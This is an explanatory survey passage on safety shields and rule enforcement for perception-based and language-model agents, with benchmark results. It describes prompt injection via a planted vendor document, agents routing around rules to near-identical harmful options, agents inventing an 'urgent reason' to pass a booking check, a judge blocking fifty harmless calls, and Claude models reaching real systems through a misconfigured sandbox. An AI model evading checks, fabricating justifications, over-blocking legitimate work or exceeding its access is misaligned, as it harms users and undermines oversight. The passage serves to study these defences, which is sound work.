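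Cameras produce a different kind of error because they can report the wrong state. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) studies an aircraft that uses a camera to follow a taxiway. It applies conformal prediction, a statistical method that makes a classifier output a set of answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability. The shield allows an action only if it is safe for every position in the set. In the case study, this could make reaching an unsafe state less likely than with a shield that used a single answer.

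Sometimes no action is safe for every position in the set. Scarbro and colleagues call such states "stuck" and suggest handing control to a human. The statistical guarantee applies to one image at a time. If each set has a 95% chance of containing the true position and errors are independent, the chance that 20 sets in a row all contain it is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The guarantee also requires the images in operation to come from the same distribution as the calibration images.

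That last condition can fail just because the agent steers differently from whoever collected the images and so encounters some positions more often. In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) avoid this problem by measuring the camera system's error rates separately for each true state. These rates stay the same when steering changes how often each state occurs. They put a confidence interval around each rate, and the shield allows an action only if the probability that it is safe stays above a threshold for all rates within the intervals.

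In their worked example, an action is safe in state 1 and unsafe in state 2. Before the latest observation, the probability of state 1 is between 0.4 and 0.6. The observation has a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 in state 1 and of 0.2 to 0.4 in state 2. The worst case for safety takes the lowest values for state 1 and the highest for state 2:

(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.28 / 0.52 ≈ 0.54

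The shield allows the action if the threshold is 0.5 and blocks it if the threshold is 0.6.

This guarantee holds only if the true error rates lie within the intervals and the model of the aircraft's movement is exact. The intervals leave some room for changed conditions, but their width depends on the number of labelled images, not on the variety of weather in them. If all the images show a clear day, fog could push the error rates far outside the intervals. The version with the guarantee was also too slow for the largest test problems, and Scarbro and Mangal's faster version has no such guarantee. Both versions need a fixed list of states. If the list contains only positions on the taxiway, no state represents a deer in front of the aircraft.

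### When no rule covers the hazard

Even with a correct model and perfect sensors, a shield enforces only the rules in its specification. The tank's rules concern the water level and the timing of the valve, so the tank would still count as safe if the water were hot enough to scald someone.

Missing rules become more dangerous as the agent gets better at its task. AI alignment researchers call this problem "nearest unblocked strategy". When a rule blocks the agent's best option, the agent switches to the next best, which may be very similar and just as harmful. Take an agent with three options:

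| Option | Value to the agent | Actually safe? | Blocked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | No | Yes |
| B | 9.8 | No | No |
| C | 7 | Yes | No |

The agent picks B. The rule has cost it 0.2 points and made nobody safer.

The argument that this will keep happening has three premises:

- The agent searches for whatever best achieves its goal. A rule against one route leaves the goal unchanged, so the search finds another route, and similar routes tend to work for similar reasons.
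- The domain is too rich for anyone to list all the similar routes. In tic-tac-toe, a ban on the centre square is complete, because anyone can check the other eight. A ban on one euphoric drug leaves countless other chemicals, and a language-model agent that may not use one tool can often get the same result with another.
- The agent's goal doesn't fully capture what people want. A chess program needs no endless series of patches, because the rules of chess define what counts as winning.

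If all three hold, each new rule works only until the agent gains more options or becomes better at searching, and then people have to add another.

The argument also assumes that harmful options tend to score higher than safe ones. If B in the table were worth 6, the agent would choose C and the gap in the rules would do no harm. The assumption is plausible when people write rules in response to bad behavior, since the agent behaved that way because it scored well, and similar behavior probably scores well too. The amount of harm also depends on the agent's skill. With the table's values, an agent that always picks the highest value does harm every time, while one that chose at random between B and C would do harm half the time.

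A shield's computation covers every action in every state of its model, so the tank's agent can't find a loophole like opening the valve at 94 litres. It could find one only in something that the model or the specification leaves out.

An early real example is Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko, which designed fleets for a naval war-game tournament around 1981. The rules required fleets to hold some ships back as fuel tenders. Eurisko used warships for this and swapped them with damaged ships from the front. The organizers changed the rules to make swapping slower, but by Lenat's account the changes created more loopholes than they closed. In one of the new designs, a damaged ship sank itself so that it wouldn't make the fleet less agile. Tournaments reward players for finding loopholes, though, so this example is weak evidence of how common the problem is elsewhere.

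One proposed solution is for the agent to learn a general restriction from the individual patches. Suppose a cleaning robot breaks a white vase, so its owner forbids breaking white vases. Then it breaks a blue one, and the owner forbids breaking blue ones too. A robot that looked for what the patches had in common might conclude that it shouldn't break any vases. Even the first patch requires some generalization, because the robot must recognize a white vase in any room and any light.

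This should work best against close substitutes, because if B closely resembles A, a rule learned from A has a good chance of covering B. It should work worst for hazards unlike any patch. A hundred rules about vases, for example, are unlikely to teach the robot to keep a wet mop away from a power socket. Supporters hope that enough varied patches would teach even very different restrictions, but they treat this as an open question. The robot might instead learn to manipulate the person who writes the patches. A learned rule will also contain mistakes, and an agent that searches hard for the best permitted option is likely to find them.

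Writing rules about outcomes instead of actions also helps. "Don't swing the broom near the shelf" still lets the robot knock the vase over with its arm, while "no vase may break" covers the broom, the arm and everything else. Shields already use such rules. The tank's specification forbids overflow, and the computation finds every way the agent could cause an overflow in the model, including ways nobody listed. If A and B cause the same harm, an outcome rule blocks both and the agent chooses C.

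If two actions cause different harms, a rule that forbids the harm from one still permits the other. Rules about outcomes also rely on a model to predict the harm and on sensors to report the state, so they can fail when either is wrong. A very broad rule such as "harm nobody" nominally covers every hazard, but a shield can't enforce it until someone specifies which states count as harm.

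## Rules on the actions of language-model agents

An engineer can list all six of a forklift robot's actions, but nobody can list every possible action of a language-model agent. The agent produces text, some of which consists of tool calls, which are structured requests to run an outside function. A call contains the tool's name and its arguments, such as "send email" with a recipient and a body. The names form a short list, but the body can be any text.

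The effects are even harder to list. A program can compute the water tank's winning region because the model covers every way the level can change. An agent with access to a company's files and email usually has no such model. Even a single command can be hard to judge from its text. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that uploads a harmless status report to an outside website, then copies a confidential inventory into the report file and runs the same upload command again. The command's text hasn't changed, but this time it would leak the inventory.

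Developers therefore rely mostly on written rules. They can apply these rules while the model is writing a tool call, or check the finished call against them before it runs.

### Masking tokens during generation

A language model writes one token (a word or word fragment) at a time, and software can mask tokens by changing their logits, as it does for a game-playing agent. If it masks every token that would break the required format or spell an unlisted tool name, the model can't produce a malformed call or call an unlisted tool. But a well-formed call to a permitted tool can still cause harm, for example by sending an email that leaks a trade secret.

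Some masks also change with the situation. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that masks a tool's name only if every possible call to that tool would break a rule at the current step. If the agent may book a train but not a flight, the mask has to allow "book_", which begins both "book_train" and "book_flight", and block only the continuation "flight".

The arguments of a call are harder to control because MENTOR restricts each one separately. If business class is allowed on one route but not another, the class and the route are each acceptable alone, so a forbidden combination can get through. Anand and colleagues therefore also check the finished call.

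### Where the text of an email came from

A check on a finished call can still miss a hazard if it considers only that call. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, give this example:

1. A user asks an agent to summarize a vendor's document and email the summary.
2. The agent reads the document, which contains a planted instruction to send internal data to an outside address. This kind of attack is called prompt injection.
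3. The agent reads a sensitive internal file.
4. The agent tries to send an email to an outside recipient.

A rule applied to a single email call can check only the recipient and the body. Blocking all outside email stops legitimate work, but allowing all of it lets the data leak. Searching the body for confidential phrases fails if the agent has paraphrased them.

Palumbo and colleagues' software, FORGE, keeps a record of where information came from. It stores each message, tool call and result as an event, and links it to the earlier events that may have influenced it. The vendor's document carries the label "untrusted" and the internal file the label "sensitive". Any event that depends on a labelled event gets the same label, however many steps lie between them. The rule then blocks an outside email that has both labels:

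| The email draws on | Untrusted | Sensitive | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A public document | No | No | Allow |
| The vendor's document | Yes | No | Allow |
| The internal file | No | Yes | Allow |
| The vendor's document and the internal file | Yes | Yes | Block |

The third row shows the limits of the rule. The rule is meant to stop outsiders from hijacking the agent, so it doesn't stop an agent from sending a confidential file to the wrong customer by mistake. Missing labels are another weak point, because FORGE treats any fact it can't derive as false. A sensitive file that nobody has labelled therefore counts as harmless.

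The record also causes needless blocks. FORGE assumes everything in the conversation may have influenced the model's next message, so once the agent has read both documents, the rule would block even an email about lunch to an outside recipient.

FORGE guarantees that no call forbidden by the rules will run, provided that every relevant action passes through the check and the recorded facts are accurate. The guarantee does not cover whether the rules are adequate.

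In a small test of a similar attack, an agent protected only by a prompt telling it not to leak data sent secret files to the attacker in all five trials. With the rule in place, the agent never sent them, and it still completed the harmless version of the task every time.

A larger test used AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in the results of banking, travel, Slack and office tools. Palumbo and colleagues ran 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacks, five times for each setup. In every setup below, the software also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results:

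| Restriction | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| Allow-list of tools, chosen by a language model for each request | 3.1% | 73.4% |
| No consequential calls after reading untrusted text | 0.6% | 33.2% |
| Rules on what the user asked for and where each target came from | 0.9% | 62.5% |

The rules in the last row stopped nearly all attacks but also blocked about a quarter of the ordinary tasks that the agent would otherwise have completed. The benchmark counts some attacks as successful even when FORGE blocked the harmful call. Without those cases, the last row's attack rate is 0.2%, and the remaining successful attacks involve the agent's final written answer, which FORGE didn't check in this test.

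Sistla and colleagues' system, Tether, finds out what a shell command does by running it in a disposable copy of the file system, where it holds back network requests and records the command's effects. If the rules permit everything the command did, Tether applies the changes to the real file system. Otherwise it discards them. In the status report example, the report file takes on the "sensitive" label of the inventory copied into it, so Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second.

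On two coding benchmarks, Tether blocked every attack within its scope and wrongly blocked 2.3% and 5.0% of harmless runs. The scope excludes systems whose activity Tether doesn't trace, and attacks that break no rule about the flow of information, such as deliberately writing a wrong calculation into a program.

### Rules from a manual

Many organizations already have staff manuals that can supply these rules, and MENTOR turns such a manual into a shield. Anand and colleagues give the example of a business travel manual that requires a distance check before any booking, forbids flights under 500 km, and allows business class only if the trip is urgent and no economy seat is available.

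The system builds the shield once for each manual:

1. A language model translates the manual into temporal logic, with separate limits on the arguments of calls.
2. A second model writes sample runs and labels each as compliant or not.
3. A program compares these labels with the verdicts of the formal rules. The models revise the rules or the labels until they agree or reach a limit on the number of rounds.
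4. Another program turns the temporal rules into a game, in which the opponent chooses the results of the tools. It marks the calls that would break a rule, either at once or unavoidably later, and the calls that bring the agent closer to finishing.

This game does have a winning region, but only with respect to the manual. If the manual doesn't mention hurricanes, flying into one doesn't count as a failure in the game.

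Suppose a user wants to travel from Toronto to Chicago in business class and gives no urgent reason. The agent first tries to book a train. MENTOR blocks the call, quotes the rule and suggests a distance check. The distance is 700 km, so a flight is acceptable. When the agent tries to book business class, MENTOR blocks that too and suggests economy. MENTOR also tracks each route separately, so the distance check for Toronto to Chicago wouldn't permit a booking from Toronto to Montreal.

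An agent could obey every prohibition by doing nothing. MENTOR therefore keeps a list of unfinished duties (in this example, the booking) and prevents the agent from ending the task until the list is empty. In the main tests, however, it allowed the agent to end the task after 25 calls, even with duties unfinished.

Anand and colleagues measured how often an agent completed a task correctly in all five of its runs. With MENTOR's written feedback, GPT-5.4 mini improved from 34% to 61% on airline tasks and from 21% to 40% on retail tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 55% to 64% on airline tasks, but its gain on retail tasks, from 23% to 26%, was within the margin of error. On workplace tasks, the small open model Gemma 4 scored 51% alone, 72% with MENTOR and 62% with AgentSpec, which enforces rules but doesn't suggest what to do instead. Gemma 4 scored 28% with DynaGuard, in which a language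 model judges each call. In one run, DynaGuard blocked 50 calls in a row, including harmless lookups, because it misapplied a rule about asking for confirmation.

Several kinds of error remain:

- **Translation.** Agreement with the sample runs is evidence that the formal rules are right, but no proof. On the workplace tasks, the open model Qwen3 succeeded in all three of its runs 64% of the time with rules translated by Claude Opus 5, and 34% with rules translated by a Claude Sonnet model.
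- **Labelling.** A language model converts free-text requests and tool results into facts for the shield, so a mistake gives the shield the wrong state. In one domain, replacing GPT-4.1 in this role with untuned open models cut Qwen3's score from 80% to 7% or less.
- **Ignored advice.** In a simulated clinic, Llama 3.1 had to check the food supplies before giving a patient food. It ignored the suggestion, repeated the blocked call and left the patient untreated. With token masking, which also made the suggested calls more likely, it succeeded.
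- **Unchecked text.** MENTOR checks only tool calls, so the agent can still tell a customer something false.

### What refusals cost

In *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026) measured the drawbacks of blocking an agent's calls in a simulated medical evacuation service. Their shield combines rules about locations, the order of events and the content of text. It tries each call on a copy of the simulated world and blocks it if the result breaks a rule.

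In the first experiment, the language model Llama 3.2 3B planned the evacuations with and without an injected malicious instruction, and with and without the shield. Each of the four conditions had twelve episodes. Without the shield, the agent reached a forbidden state in six of the attacked episodes and one of the benign ones. With the shield, it never did. The shield blocked more calls in benign episodes, an average of 4.6 per episode, than in attacked ones, where the average was 2.4.

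These figures count refused calls, not failed missions, and an agent that repeats a refused call adds to the count each time. With only twelve episodes per condition, the difference may also be partly due to chance. Still, enforcement clearly hinders ordinary use, and a test that consists only of attacks can't measure that effect.

The second experiment replaced the language model with a scripted planner that always tried the fastest option and contained no rules on sharing medical records. After a refusal, the planner used the stated reason to choose another hospital or request a missing permission. Kekatos and colleagues ran 400 episodes, varying whether the fastest hospital was permitted, whether any permitted hospital was reachable, whether permission already existed, and whether the record contained protected health information.

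| | Without shield | With shield |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes that broke a rule | 77% | 0% |
| Episodes that delivered the record | 100% | 85% |

The shield refused at least one call in 308 episodes. In 248 of these, the planner still found a permitted way to deliver the record, and in the other 60 no permitted hospital was reachable. Refusals typically led to two extra tool calls and one extra round of planning. Without the shield, 308 episodes broke a rule, so there is no sign that the shield blocked calls needlessly. But the planner followed a script for each kind of refusal, and Llama 3.1's behavior in the clinic shows that a real model may not respond as well.

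Refusals can also improve results when following the rules is part of the task. In a customer-service benchmark, FORGE raised the average success rate on airline tasks from 74.7% to 81.5%. The gains came in tasks where it blocked at least one call, giving the agent a chance to correct its mistake.

### Allow-lists and strict rules

An allow-list of tools that includes email can't distinguish a harmless email from a leak. Adding a strict rule for each call can still leave many attacks undetected and often block legitimate calls. Kekatos and colleagues tested a simple check that refused any release, transfer or deletion of a record with casualty identifiers. It missed six of nine attacks and refused a call in three of nine legitimate runs because it kept no record of permissions granted earlier. Their full shield made no errors on these cases, but they had designed the attacks themselves, around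 their own rules.

An overly strict check can keep an agent in an unsafe state. In *SiLR*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that control a simulated power grid, where, unusually, a simulator can predict the effect of each call. The grid starts with overloaded lines, and fixing it takes several steps. A check that allowed only actions leading to a fully safe grid blocked every first step, so the agent recovered the grid in 0 of 21 episodes. The agent recovered it in all 21 with a graded check, which allowed any action that overloaded no new line and made no existing overload noticeably worse.

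Zhou and colleagues point out that a refusal also leads the agent to propose another action. This action may be better, or it may be a close substitute for the blocked one, as in the nearest unblocked strategy problem. In Anand and colleagues' travel tests, the booking tool rejected business class and replied that an urgent reason was required, and unshielded agents often invented one. MENTOR accepts a reason only if the user's request contained it.

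### Actions outside the check

A runtime check covers only the actions that pass through it. Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari (2026) found this in *guardscope* when they compared the decision records of such checks with the operating system's record of what agents did.

A restriction can also be missing altogether while everyone believes it is in place. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during security tests. Claude's instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. The models ran without the cyber safeguards of Anthropic's released products, which is standard in such tests, so preventing outside harm depended heavily on the isolation. Anthropic's first search,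 of about 141,000 transcripts, found only three of the four cases because it missed a set of tests that also had internet access.
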